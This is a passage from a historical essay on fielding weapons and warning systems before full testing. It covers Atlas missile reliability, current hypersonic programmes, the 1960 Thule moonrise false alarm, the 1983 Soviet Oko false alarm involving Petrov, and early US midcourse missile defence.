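A system that succeeds 55 percent of the time needs about 42 launches on average to get five successes in a row, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time needs about seven. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many launches it took to get the five. The museum's account doesn't give that number, so the five successes alone cannot support the 55 percent lower bound on the success rate that they would have supported if the test had been fixed in advance at five launches.

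Schriever could have answered that his people rewrote procedures and retrained crews between launches, so the later launches tested a better system than the earlier ones. That is a fair defense of the rule as a way to decide when to stop repairing. The rule is still a weak measurement, particularly of whether Air Force crews could launch the missile alone, since only two of the five launches provided evidence on that question, which had prompted the exercise.

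The Air Force kept deploying Atlas while the missile's reliability was still in doubt. Strategic Air Command received the first full Atlas squadron at Warren on August 30, 1960, just before the failures. Two more followed in March 1961, in the middle of Golden Ram, and completed the Series D deployment. Atlas was declared operational in September 1959, but for the 23 months from then until the end of Golden Ram, the Air Force had not shown that it could launch the missile reliably by itself. Those months included most of the period for which American estimators most feared a Soviet attack. The missiles on alert may have deterred an attack anyway, since the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs and could not count on every Atlas failing.

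### Hypersonic missiles today

The United States is again fielding long-range missiles under pressure from a rival. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) defines hypersonic weapons as maneuvering weapons that fly at five times the speed of sound or more. Some are glide vehicles, which glide to the target after a rocket launches them.

ARRW, a glide weapon carried by Air Force bombers, failed three flight tests in a row, succeeded in three during 2022, and failed at least once more in 2023, after which the Air Force tried to cancel it. On September 29, 2026, the service instead awarded Lockheed Martin $694 million to begin production. Harper (2026), in *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program*, quotes Mark Gunzinger, a former Pentagon official now at a research institute, as saying China had "stolen a march" on the United States. His remark shows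 that people are thinking about the rivalry, but an outside analyst's view is weak evidence that rivalry determined the timing. Carlton Haelig, an analyst at another institute, told Harper that the services sometimes keep weapons in development longer than necessary, and that buying a working first version while improving the next can make sense.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the first version works well. The Air Force has kept the number of missiles and the delivery dates secret. Congress seems less enthusiastic about the next version, which would have a new seeker for hitting moving ships. *Ship-Killing ARRW Hypersonic Missile Variant Struggling To Get Full Support From Lawmakers* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators proposed in November to cut its funding by about three-quarters, calling the request "early to need".

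The overlap is easier to see in HACM, a hypersonic cruise missile the Air Force is also developing. The program plans five flight tests. According to GAO's 2026 review, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), program officials regard the first three as critical for deciding whether to start buying the missile in fiscal year 2027. The decision could therefore come before the last two tests.

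Dark Eagle, the Army's ground-launched glide weapon, has the fullest public record. The Army planned three flight tests before fielding the first battery in 2023. By 2021, according to Defense News (2025), the unit in Washington State already had its launchers and all its other equipment, but no live missiles. Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) lists what followed:

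- October 2021: the booster failed, so the glide vehicle never had a chance to fly.
- June 2022: a test of the whole missile failed.
- June 2024: a missile flew more than 2,000 miles from a ground stand in Hawaii to the Marshall Islands, the first complete success.
- December 2024: a missile flew successfully from the Army's own launcher for the first time.
- March 2026: another launch succeeded, from Cape Canaveral.

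Three successes in a row support a lower bound of 37 percent, and less if the earlier failures count.

Unlike the Atlas program, the Army and Navy, which share the missile, stopped production after the failures until a test succeeded. This limited the number of missiles they might later have to change, but GAO found that it also created a production bottleneck. The first battery came more than two years late.

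The Army was less cautious with the later batteries. GAO reported that the second battery, due in early 2027, would include a slightly modified missile that had not flown as of January 2026, and that the design of the third battery's missile was not final. The Army had already ordered the third battery's launchers. The second battery was also running at least six months late. According to Breaking Defense, GAO attributed the delay to "missing, inconsistent, and unclear work standards" in missile production.

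The Army activated its first operational Dark Eagle battery at a ceremony on December 12, 2025. Sandboxx's *Military still faces delays in its hypersonic weapon programs* reports that the battery's first eight missiles had not arrived. That week, the Pentagon's test office told Bloomberg that rigorous operational testing had not yet shown that the weapon was effective and maintainable (Bloomberg Government, *US Army Says It's On Track to Deploy First US Hypersonic Weapon*, 2025).

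In DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, the test office judged that it had too little data to evaluate the weapon's effectiveness, its suitability for use by soldiers, or its ability to survive. It did not expect enough data until operational tests ended in early 2027. The Navy's flight and sled tests in fiscal year 2024 had used no realistic targets, so they did not directly show how the weapon affects one. The Army had not yet tested the system against cyberattack, jamming or enemy fire.

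Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile programs, did not wait that long to declare Dark Eagle ready. Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* quoted him on November 30, 2026: "It is fully fielded. It is ready to go."

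## Switching on a warning radar before it was complete: Greenland, 1960

In the autumn of 1960, Air Force crews were failing to launch Atlas missiles, and bombers still made up most of the American nuclear force. The bombers needed warning of an attack to get off the ground in time. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was designed to provide it from sites in Thule, Greenland; Clear, Alaska; and Fylingdales, England. The Air Force put Thule on watch first, on October 1, 1960, before the builders had finished calibrating the equipment. Four days later, the rising moon set off the system's highest alarm.

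### How the radar predicted an impact

Thule had four search radars, each with a fixed antenna 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Together they covered a 160-degree arc over northern Europe and north central Asia. A switching system swept each radar's beam from side to side within seconds by feeding radio energy to different parts of the antenna in turn. Each radar did this at two angles, producing one flat fan of radio energy 3.5 degrees above the horizon and another at 7 degrees.

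A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one. Ray describes how the system would turn this into a warning:

1. At each crossing, the radar measured the missile's direction and distance. With the known angle of the fan, these gave its position.
2. A computer worked out the missile's course and speed from the positions and the time between them.
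3. A missile coasts along a predictable curve once its engines stop. The computer extended that curve to the ground and forecast the impact point to within a radius of 300 miles.

The two crossings should come close together. By a rough calculation, they would be a minute or less apart for a missile 2,000 kilometers away and climbing at two kilometers a second.

The system's other type of radar, the tracker, had a dish that could turn in any direction and follow a single object. It was meant to check what the fans had found, which would reduce false alarms and improve the impact forecast. Planners expected the two types together to have a 99 percent chance of detecting a missile raid and to give 15 to 37 minutes' warning.

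### What was missing on October 1

Thule began warning duty without a tracker, partly because of haste and partly because of money. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a formerly secret study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, traces the decision to January 1958. The defense secretary wanted Thule working in 1959, but the trackers were still in development, so the plan was to start with search radars alone and add trackers later. In May he capped spending on Thule, Clear and their display center in Colorado at $822.7 million. To stay under the cap, the Air Force reduced the search radars from three fans to two. That November it approved a first phase in which neither Thule nor Clear had trackers. By then the target date for Thule had slipped to September 1960, and the Air Force accepted a limited capability to stay close to that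 date.

In August 1960 the Air Force wanted four trackers for the two sites but could pay for only one, which it assigned to Thule. A later start date would not have supplied all four without more money. But more money might not have put a tracker at Thule in time, because in June 1961 the Air Force still wanted to keep one in New Jersey to complete the system's testing, according to a history by NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command.

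| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1955 | Air Force proposes the system, then shelves it over cost |
| November 1957 | Air Force revives it, five weeks after Sputnik |
| May 1958 | Construction begins at Thule |
| August 1960 | All four search radars are in place |
| October 1, 1960 | Initial operational capability |
| December 31, 1960 | Air Force declares the site manually operable |
| January 30, 1961 | Air Force declares it automatically operable |
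| June–December 1961 | Engineers test the tracker |
| January 5, 1962 | Air Defense Command takes over from the builders |

Ray records that some construction went ahead while engineers were still developing the equipment. The overlap caused less trouble than it did at the Atlas bases, probably because the designers started from radar technology that already worked. The search radar was an improved version of an existing one, and Project Jukebox's *Ballistic Early Warning System Site* describes the whole system as an expansion of known radar technology rather than a significant innovation.

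The table shows a three-month gap between the declared capability and the date when inspectors were satisfied that people could operate the site by hand. The Clear site, which NORAD counted as reaching initial capability on June 30, 1961, illustrates what "initial" meant in practice. It had one computer and no spare. Staff read warnings off the computer and passed them by voice or teletype to Colorado, where people entered them into the display by hand. Thule probably worked similarly during its first months. Ray dates Clear's initial capability three months later, to September 30, so the gap between declared and real capability depends partly on whose declaration one uses.

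Thule also lacked its second line of communication. Every warning was supposed to travel to Colorado by two separate routes, so that a break in one would not cut the site off. The first route used an undersea cable to Newfoundland. Ray dates the cable to September 1960 in one place and December in another. The second route, a chain of radio stations through Baffin Island and Labrador, was not fully working until September 15, 1961.

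### The moonrise alarm

On October 5, 1960, the display in NORAD's operations center went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. Ray writes that something had crossed the radar's lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. Wainstein and colleagues mention echoes in only one fan, and add that staff at first misidentified them as a possible missile threat. Both accounts agree that NORAD treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points. Strategic Air Command also treated it as false.

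The moon is far beyond the search radar's range of 2,500 nautical miles, but its echo is strong enough for the radar to detect. A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return, which is about three hundredths of a second from the edge of Thule's range. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* gives the delay for the moon as 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar had sent out many more pulses. The equipment could match the old echo to a recent pulse and register the moon as a much nearer object.

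It could not make the moon move like a missile. A missile's whole flight from the Soviet Union to the United States takes 33 to 46 minutes, so one that spent 20 of them between the two fans would fit no possible attack. (Even 20 minutes looks too short for the moon. So far north it climbs at most about 3.5 degrees an hour, and should take an hour to get from the middle of one fan to the middle of the other. Ray's figure may be the time between leaving the lower beam and entering the upper, since each beam has some thickness.)

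The display was built to show where missiles had come from, where they would land, and how many minutes remained before the next impact. Without these predictions, NORAD's officers had an alarm at the highest level but no target or arrival time. They were right to disbelieve the alarm, but their evidence was weaker than it would have been a year later. The lack of predicted impacts could have meant either that the object was harmless or that the computer was not working properly. The system had been in service for less than a week and had not yet passed inspection. A working tracker would have provided a separate check by following the object and showing how slowly it moved.

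The repair was simple. Engineers changed the system so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computer.

### What later accounts added

The best-known version of the story is more frightening. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, wrote that the system indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats the figure but acknowledges that some accounts describe a calm check and others a sense of panic. Neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues give a percentage. Someone may have converted alarm level five into a probability, but the official accounts don't express alarm levels as probabilities.

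They do not describe a massive attack either. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* puts the number of reported missiles in the dozens, but in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a report for the *Washington Star*, Fryklund (1962) recalled a signal that a single missile was on its way. Gulf News also reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. This is close to Ray's account, but his level five was a reading on a display, which does not show that any forces prepared for war.

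According to Time, a "frantic flap" spread over the continent and bombers stood poised on runways. Fryklund says only that Strategic Air Command responded quickly and stopped well short of war, which is consistent with some precautions. The bombers on the runways may belong to a false alarm a year later, when bombers certainly did move. Time also reports that Brainerd Holmes, who ran the project at RCA, its main contractor, was at home in bed when he heard the signals described by telephone and realized that the radar had detected the moon. That is plausible, though the official accounts don't mention him.

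The missing impact predictions are enough to explain why the alert was called off, and they are the only reason either official account gives. In another popular version, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a senior NORAD officer named Slemon called it off because the Soviet Union would not launch a massive strike on its own leader. Slemon may well have thought of this, since Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

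Borning's claim that nobody had thought about the moon is better supported. In 1957 the Air Force required the designers to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, so someone had considered natural echoes, but Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the moon. In a shorter essay of the same title, Borning argues that proving the system met its specification would not have exposed the fault, because the fault was in the specification. Wright similarly says that nobody discovered the problem until the system was in use.

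However, a trial run before the system entered service would almost certainly have produced the same alarm. The moon climbs through those angles every month, so the builders needed only to run the radars, computer and display together for a month before October 1, with nobody relying on the result. The search radars had been in place since August. The designers might have forgotten the moon on any schedule, but under this one a real watch began before they discovered the mistake.

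### Interference, satellites and cut cables

Investigators traced the next false alarms to electrical interference from vehicles driving near the antennas and from signal generators that technicians used to maintain the receivers. The Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and had the technicians use the generators only inside shielded rooms. These alarms caused little reaction at NORAD because they appeared in only one radar fan.

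Satellites and their fragments were harder to dismiss because they crossed both radar fans, at Clear as well as Thule. The radar requirement dated from a month after the first satellite launch, and by 1961 enough objects were in orbit to cause repeated alarms. In July engineers installed a modification that stopped satellite data from triggering alarms. Electrical arcing impaired the search radars' switches, and fishing trawlers cut the undersea cables. Ray reports that the Air Force soon corrected both problems.

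Protecting the radars against jamming took much longer. The 1957 requirement had called for such protection, but tests in the summer of 1961 showed that the radars needed more. Air Defense Command asked for ten improvements, at an estimated cost of over $40 million. The three quickest were a noise monitor, a generator of test targets, and a jamming simulator, which together cost $160,000 and were at the sites by May 1962. The permanent improvements were due sometime in 1966, six years after Thule went on watch. Wainstein and colleagues note that this weakness was partly offset because an enemy who blacked out the radar would give commanders a reason to suspect an attack.

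The most serious alarm came from a communications failure. Before dawn one day late in 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, a signal board at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha showed a problem with BMEWS. Officers tried to call NORAD and found the lines dead. Destroying the radars would have been a logical first move in an attack, and the command's head, General Thomas Power, ordered the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways. The lines came back after about four minutes.

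Fryklund explains that the backup lines all ran together at one point, where the trouble occurred. This was a common-cause failure in a network that, in theory, could not fail all at once. It was more dangerous because Air Force headquarters had earlier rejected a plan to send warnings from the radar sites directly to Omaha, and had routed them through NORAD instead. Losing contact with NORAD therefore also meant losing contact with the radars. By April 1962 the Air Force had separated the lines.

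Neither the 1961 alarm nor the one in 1960 put a nuclear weapon in the air. Power could act on an ambiguous signal because moving bombers to a runway did not commit him to an attack, and even after takeoff they would have turned back unless they received a further order. Missiles could not be recalled after launch. Wainstein and colleagues treat the ability to recall bombers as a particular strength, and it also made an immature warning system much safer to use. The 1961 alarm also served as an accidental operational test. Half of the bomber force was ready for takeoff in twelve and a half minutes, within the 15 minutes of warning that BMEWS was supposed to provide.

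### Fifteen months under the contractor

RCA ran Thule around the clock with about 700 people from October 1960 until the handover in January 1962. The Air Force had planned from the start for a contractor to operate the system for at least two years, so the handover came early.

In those fifteen months, RCA and the Air Force finished the calibration, removed three sources of false alarms, built and tested the tracker, and learned how vulnerable the radars were to jamming. Most of the repairs were cheap because they changed how the computer filtered echoes or how people worked near the antennas, and none required rebuilding a 1,500-ton antenna. Air Defense Command received a clearly better system than the one the United States had begun to rely on.

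The period resembled a long developmental test, except that the country was already relying on the system. RCA's presence distorted the results less than Convair's had with Atlas. RCA's staff ran the radars, but military officers in Colorado and Omaha had to judge the warnings from the first week, and they correctly judged the one caused by the moon to be false.

The Air Force could have had most of these benefits without the declaration. RCA could have run the same radars over the same months as a trial, with NORAD watching the display and treating any warning as unproven. The early date added official permission to act on a warning, and perhaps some deterrence, since Ray says the planners hoped the radar would make Soviet leaders less willing to attack. That was a small gain because so few Soviet missiles were in service, although American estimators did not yet know how few there were.

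Some gaps remained years after the handover. In 1964 NORAD was still asking for improvements to make BMEWS a "high-confidence system". It wanted a tracker for Clear, which was due around mid-1966, and better coverage of missiles arriving at low angles. The Defense Department turned down a radar to fill the low-altitude gap between Greenland and England.

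## Accepting a warning system with known faults: the Soviet satellites

The Soviet Union had no equivalent of Greenland, so it could not build warning radars close to American missile bases. Podvig (1994) estimated in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* that radars on home soil gave about ten minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile, because the curve of the Earth hid the missile for most of its flight. A satellite that detected the flame of the missile's engines could give about thirty. Soviet engineers began work on such satellites in the late 1960s and named the system Oko, Russian for "eye". The military formally accepted it in December 1982, and nine months later it falsely reported an American missile attack.

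### Looking past the edge of the Earth

A missile's flame gives off strong infrared light, but sunlit clouds also look bright in infrared. A satellite that looks straight down has to tell the two apart. Soviet designers avoided the problem by viewing the American missile fields almost edge-on, so that a rising missile would appear against black space.

This works only if the satellite is low in the sky as seen from the missile. Podvig gives the greatest permissible angle above the horizon, α, at the point where the missile's engines burn out:

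cos α = (Earth's radius + height of cloud tops) / (Earth's radius + burnout height)

With Earth's radius at 6,378 kilometers, clouds at an altitude of 10 kilometers and burnout at 200, the ratio is 0.971 and α is about 14 degrees. If the satellite is higher in the sky than that, its line of sight passes through the missile and into the clouds.

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, used a slightly stricter limit of 12 degrees. Each satellite followed a long ellipse that took it from about 600 kilometers above the Earth to 39,700 and back, twice a day. It moved slowly near its highest point, so it stayed in a useful position for hours. But the Earth turned underneath, so the satellite was on the wrong side of the world at its next high point and had only one useful pass of about six hours a day. A continuous watch needed at least four satellites,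 and the design provided for nine so that several could observe the same bases at once.

Sunlight could shine straight into a satellite's telescope. Podvig estimated in 1994 that this cut the useful watch to three hours or less for a satellite whose pass fell around sunset at the missile bases. Sunlight could also reflect off clouds and cause false alarms. Forden, Podvig and Postol, in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), believe the designers reduced this risk with a filter that admitted only wavelengths absorbed by water vapor and carbon dioxide, so that sunlight reflected from low clouds would fade on its long path through the air. The air also hid a missile until it had climbed at least 10 kilometers, so the designers gave up some warning time for fewer false alarms. The filter helped much less with high clouds, which have little air above them.

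### From first launch to acceptance

The first satellite flew in September 1972. Of the 13 launched by the end of 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, so a fault that engineers might have repaired became permanent. According to Podvig, 11 of 31 satellites were lost to these charges before the designers removed them in 1983. (His table of launches marks 14 of the first 31 as self-destructed, one of them in 1986.)

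| Date | Official status | Working satellites | Could they detect launches from US missile bases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Limited duty | Usually two at most | No |
| 1980 | Limited duty | Four | No |
| Early 1981 | Limited duty | Five | Yes, after a change of orbits |
| Mid-1982 | Awaiting full acceptance | Seven | Yes, around the clock |
| September 1983 | Full combat duty | Seven | Yes, around the clock |

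The satellites on limited duty in 1978 could not cover the missile bases because their paths lay about 30 degrees too far west. Podvig thinks they were probably observing American test launches from California. Oko therefore had an official combat role two to three years before it could have detected the attack it was built to detect. The comparable gap at Thule was three months.

When the system was formally accepted in 1982, it provided real coverage, but its equipment was still unreliable. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defense forces, left a frank account, reprinted in the Russian memorial volume *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility") (Поздеев, 2019). He blamed the missed deadlines mainly on software and the poor reliability of the first satellites, and wrote that Oko's capabilities still "left much to be desired" when it went on full duty.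 Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) also describes the system as not fully ready.

Events over the next few months confirmed this. The Soviet Union launched two replacement satellites between the acceptance and the false alarm. One failed after less than four months, the other never reached its working orbit, and both self-destructed.

The military knew about these weaknesses when it accepted the system, but it may not have known about the fault that caused the false alarm. Votintsev wrote that the designers did not yet fully understand what happened when a satellite passed between sunlight and the Earth's shadow. Neither he nor Podvig cites an acceptance report that would show whether anyone had listed this as a risk.

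### The night of September 26, 1983

Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Oko's command center south of Moscow. He was also deputy head of the department responsible for the system's algorithms, and spent most of his working time on its software. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued to the sun. They suggest that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight toward the satellite like mirrors, which is possible near the equinox, though they had no record of the clouds that day.

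The software reported one launch and, within minutes, four more. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes what followed. Together, these reports triggered a "missile attack" warning, which the computer sent automatically to the early-warning army's command center. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and programs and found no malfunction. But the satellites also transmitted a picture that operators could examine for themselves, and it did not confirm any launch. Petrov told the command center that the alarm was false.

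The picture gave him a separate check, which the crew at Thule had lacked at moonrise in 1960. He also doubted the warning because he thought a sudden attack unlikely even in a tense year, and did not believe that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He knew, too, that the system was new and had raised false alarms before.

Witnesses disagree about how far the alarm traveled. Votintsev wrote that Petrov stopped it from leaving the satellite command center. General Yevgeny Gavrilin, who took part in the investigation, also thought it had been contained. But General Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded Petrov's unit, recalled that the center did pass the warning to the next command post. Podvig now concludes that the warning apparently went automatically to the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. In 2002 he had written only that the system "almost generated"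 a serious false alarm. Sobinov is probably the better witness, because he came to the command center that night, while Votintsev misdated the event to July and remembered a mass launch. Petrov's account also suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information.

A high-level commission investigated and reported to the defense minister, but the generals disagree on who chaired it. Gavrilin describes three days and nights of argument in one of its working groups. The military operators and the designers' representatives blamed each other, and there was little recorded data to settle the matter. Gavrilin argued that the detector had been dazzled as its view crossed the line between day and night, much as a driver is when leaving a dark tunnel. The programmers would have to collect data on many such crossings and adjust the software. Votintsev, who led the group, agreed with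 great difficulty.

According to Podvig's summary of the finding, the software processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting, which fits Gavrilin's explanation. Petrov believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat. Sobinov remembered no reproaches from Votintsev, but Gavrilin's description of the designers suggests that Petrov had some reason to suspect this.

In May 1984 a warning satellite took up a fixed position over the Atlantic, where it could view the missile fields from another direction. A reflection that caused a false detection on one satellite was unlikely to cause one on the other. Forden and colleagues think this was probably a response to the alarm, but the Soviet Union had registered the position in 1981, so the plan predated the alarm. Satellites launched after 1985 lasted about 40 months on average, twice as long as earlier satellites that worked. Votintsev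 said the system reached its required performance in the mid-1980s, some two or three years after its acceptance.

### Did Petrov prevent a war?

In the best-known version of the story, Petrov kept a computer error from starting a nuclear war. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* says more cautiously that his decision "may have saved the world". The Soviet leaders' fear of a Western nuclear strike was certainly real. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and by 1983 the country's leader, made detecting preparations for such a strike the agency's main task.

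Podvig argues that the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated", because a warning alone would not have launched Soviet missiles. He reconstructs the procedure as follows:

1. The warning system raises an alarm, and command centers up to the General Staff assess it.
2. If the General Staff considers it valid, the duty officer contacts the political and military leaders.
3. The leaders may issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command removes the block.
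4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders may then order a launch, or decide not to.

On this account, the worst likely result of the false alarm was a preliminary command, followed by half an hour with no explosions. Podvig also found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the warning.

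The procedure suited Soviet circumstances because, without radars near the United States, the leaders would have had too little time to check a satellite warning before deciding. They also expected that enough missiles would survive a first strike for them to retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

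Other specialists describe a more dangerous system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says that Soviet command was based on launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin urged the Russian and American presidents in 2015 to abandon that concept, and his appeal implies that he thought both countries still held to it. Podvig himself wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union became able to launch on warning in 1982, when Oko joined the command system. He still accepts that such a launch was technically possible, but now thinks it would have been extremely risky and was not the plan.

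Votintsev's testimony is the hardest to reconcile with Podvig's argument. Votintsev wrote that the false alarm could have led the leaders to order a retaliatory strike by mistake and start a general nuclear war. The Russian term he used for the strike is ambiguous, since officers have applied it both to a launch before the first explosions and to one just after them. Still, Votintsev, who commanded the warning forces, evidently did not regard the rest of the procedure as a guarantee against such a mistake.

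Podvig makes the stronger case about what was likely. His version explains why the General Staff could receive false alarms fairly regularly without preparing to launch. But he relies mainly on a former officer's book and on interviews, and says there is virtually no documentary evidence on Soviet accidents. The commission's report, the General Staff's log for that night and the launch rules in force in September 1983 would help settle the question. The rules matter especially because the Soviet Union was then changing its plans so that it could fire while an attack was still under way, though Podvig says even that plan required explosions before a launch.

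### Operators who doubted their equipment

The Soviet command system had dealt with false warnings before the famous one in 1983. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The computer showed missiles coming from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a computer mistook the path of an American missile, used for calibration, for a real attack. Neither event started the launch procedure.

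People in the missile forces were also skeptical. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty of their command centers an order to go on alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognized the order as an error.

Podvig counts the operators' distrust of the system among the things that reduced the danger, and simple arithmetic supports their doubts. To use invented figures, suppose a system raises one false alarm a year and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand. There will then be about a thousand false alarms for every real attack, so an officer who doubts a lone alarm will nearly always be right.

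The same habit would have made a true warning less useful. The Soviet Union planned to retaliate even after a first strike had landed, so it could tolerate this better than a country that depended on launching quickly. In effect, the launch procedure made it safer to put an unreliable warning system on duty.

### How much rivalry hurried the acceptance

The United States had been launching warning satellites since about 1970, so the Soviet Union was catching up. Votintsev recalled that the leadership feared a surprise strike on Soviet missiles, many of which took a long time to prepare for launch. That fear helps explain why the Soviet Union wanted satellites, but it isn't evidence that anyone moved their acceptance forward.

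The schedule suggests that Oko was not rushed. It took ten years from its first launch to full acceptance, far longer than Thule took from start to finish. Forden and colleagues mention hardware "rushed into service" when explaining Petrov's suspicions about the investigators, but they give no evidence about the schedule. The American Pershing II missiles due in Europe in late 1983 are also a poor explanation for haste. Andropov feared that they could arrive in about six minutes, but Oko could detect only launches from the United States.

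The Soviet military did not accept everything it was offered. In the same years, Votintsev chaired the acceptance commission for two over-the-horizon radars, which bounced radio waves off the upper atmosphere to detect distant launches. A computer model initially put their chance of detecting a single missile at 40 percent. Votintsev insisted on recalibrating the model against stricter criteria, and the figure fell to 10–20 percent. He refused to accept the radars, despite pressure that he said came from all sides, including the commission that oversaw the arms industry. One went back to its builders for more work, and the other went on trial duty.

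Oko therefore meets two of the three conditions for a rushed program. Its sponsors feared a rival, and they accepted the system before correcting known faults. There is no good evidence for the third, that fear of the rival determined the acceptance date or brought it forward. The military may have decided, after years of delay, that seven working satellites were better than none. A decree or minutes explaining the choice of 1982 could settle the question, but neither the memoirs nor Podvig's histories cite one.

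## Deploying before operational tests: US missile defense from 2004

Fear of a rival certainly influenced the fielding date of the American Ground-based Midcourse Defense, though it may have played no part in Oko's acceptance date. To meet the deadline that President Bush had set with North Korea in mind, workers began installing interceptors in Alaska in July 2004. No interceptor of that model had flown by then, and none hit a target until September 2006.

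### From launch to collision

The system aims to stop a few long-range missiles in midcourse, the long middle part of the flight when the engines have stopped and the warhead coasts through space. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) describes the steps:

1. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the hot exhaust of the missile and alert commanders.
2. Radars on land and at sea track everything the missile has released: the warhead, the spent rocket motor, debris and possibly decoys. Some of the radars also try to pick out the warhead.
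3. Once the warhead's path is clear enough, a crew launches an interceptor towards the point where the two should meet. The interceptor consists of a booster rocket and a kill vehicle, the part that steers itself into the warhead.
4. The booster releases the kill vehicle, which looks for the warhead with its own sensors and corrects its course with small thrusters.
5. The two collide above the atmosphere at about 10 kilometers per second. The kill vehicle carries no explosive, because the impact is enough to destroy the warhead.

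At a closing speed of 10 kilometers per second, a timing error of a thousandth of a second amounts to 10 meters, enough to miss. Picking out the warhead is also hard. In February 2004 GAO reported that the system's radars could make only rudimentary distinctions between a warhead and the objects around it, so the kill vehicle would have to make the final choice.

The radars have improved since then. In a December 2023 test, according to The War Zone, a control center in Colorado directed a large floating radar towards the target. The radar picked out the target and sent back its data, and the crew then launched an interceptor from California.

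### Freedom from the usual rules

In January 2002 Defense Secretary Rumsfeld put the separate missile defense programs under the Missile Defense Agency. That year he also gave it what DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* calls nonstandard acquisition authorities, so that it could deploy new equipment as soon as the technology allowed. GAO concluded in 2006 that this had in effect deferred the Pentagon's normal purchasing regulations. Four differences mattered most:

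- The system had no fixed design and no firm requirements, as GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) explains. Testers normally judge a weapon against its requirements.
- The agency's director could change the goals for cost, numbers and performance without first asking a more senior purchasing official.
- The Pentagon classed the whole program as research, so its main cost report to Congress left out the cost of buying and operating the weapons.
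- Interceptors could go on duty without an independent operational test.

In April 2004 GAO recommended an operational test for every version the Missile Defense Agency fielded. The Defense Department refused, saying that no law required operational tests of items still in development. It said it would run them when a military service took over the equipment and before full-rate production. It therefore treated the interceptors as ready to defend the country while they were still in development and had not been operationally tested.

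Because the agency could change its goals, it was harder to see how far the program had fallen behind. In early 2003 the agency planned to have up to 20 interceptors by the end of 2005. It cut the goal to 18 after an explosion at a supplier's plant, then to 14 so it could use more interceptors in ground tests, and it delivered 10. According to GAO, this first version of the wider missile defense system cost about $1 billion more than planned, even though the agency had postponed some of the work.

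### What had flown by the end of 2004

An earlier plan, drawn up under President Clinton, called for 16 intercept attempts by the end of 2004 and three more in a formal operational test during fiscal year 2005. The agency had made nine attempts by the end of 2004. Prototypes hit the target in five of the first eight.

Unlike the interceptors in Alaska, those prototypes used a substitute booster, because the three-stage boosters meant for service had not yet flown in an intercept attempt. The target always came from California and the interceptor from Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands, which kept the closing speeds low and the interceptor's flight short. Existing radars were in the wrong places to track the target through midcourse, so testers got the tracking data by other means.

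In February 2004 GAO found that no component of the planned system had taken part in a flight test in the form the agency would deploy. This applied to the interceptors, control centers, upgraded land radars and radars on Navy ships. The new booster had flown successfully on its own that January, but the complete interceptor had not.

The agency installed six interceptors in Alaska between July and November 2004. In its review of that fiscal year, *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)*, the Pentagon test office judged that "some limited defensive capability likely exists" but that there was too little test data to describe it with confidence. The agency had postponed the first flight of the deployed model several times because ground tests kept exposing manufacturing and design problems. When the agency attempted the flight in December, the interceptor did not leave the ground. A second interceptor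 failed to launch in February 2005.

The agency had interceptors in silos by the president's date, but GAO noted in March 2005 that the system was still months away from going on alert. In June 2006, with a North Korean long-range missile on its launch pad, the Pentagon switched the system from testing to operations. The missile failed less than a minute after launch, so the United States did not have to rely on an interceptor that had not yet made a successful intercept.

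### The intercept record

The table separates the prototypes from the two models that went into service. A "hit" means that a kill vehicle struck its target.

| Date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | Prototype | Hit |
| January 2000 | Prototype | Missed: cooling of the infrared sensor failed |
| July 2000 | Prototype | Failed: kill vehicle did not separate from the booster |
| July 2001 | Prototype | Hit |
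| December 2001 | Prototype | Hit |
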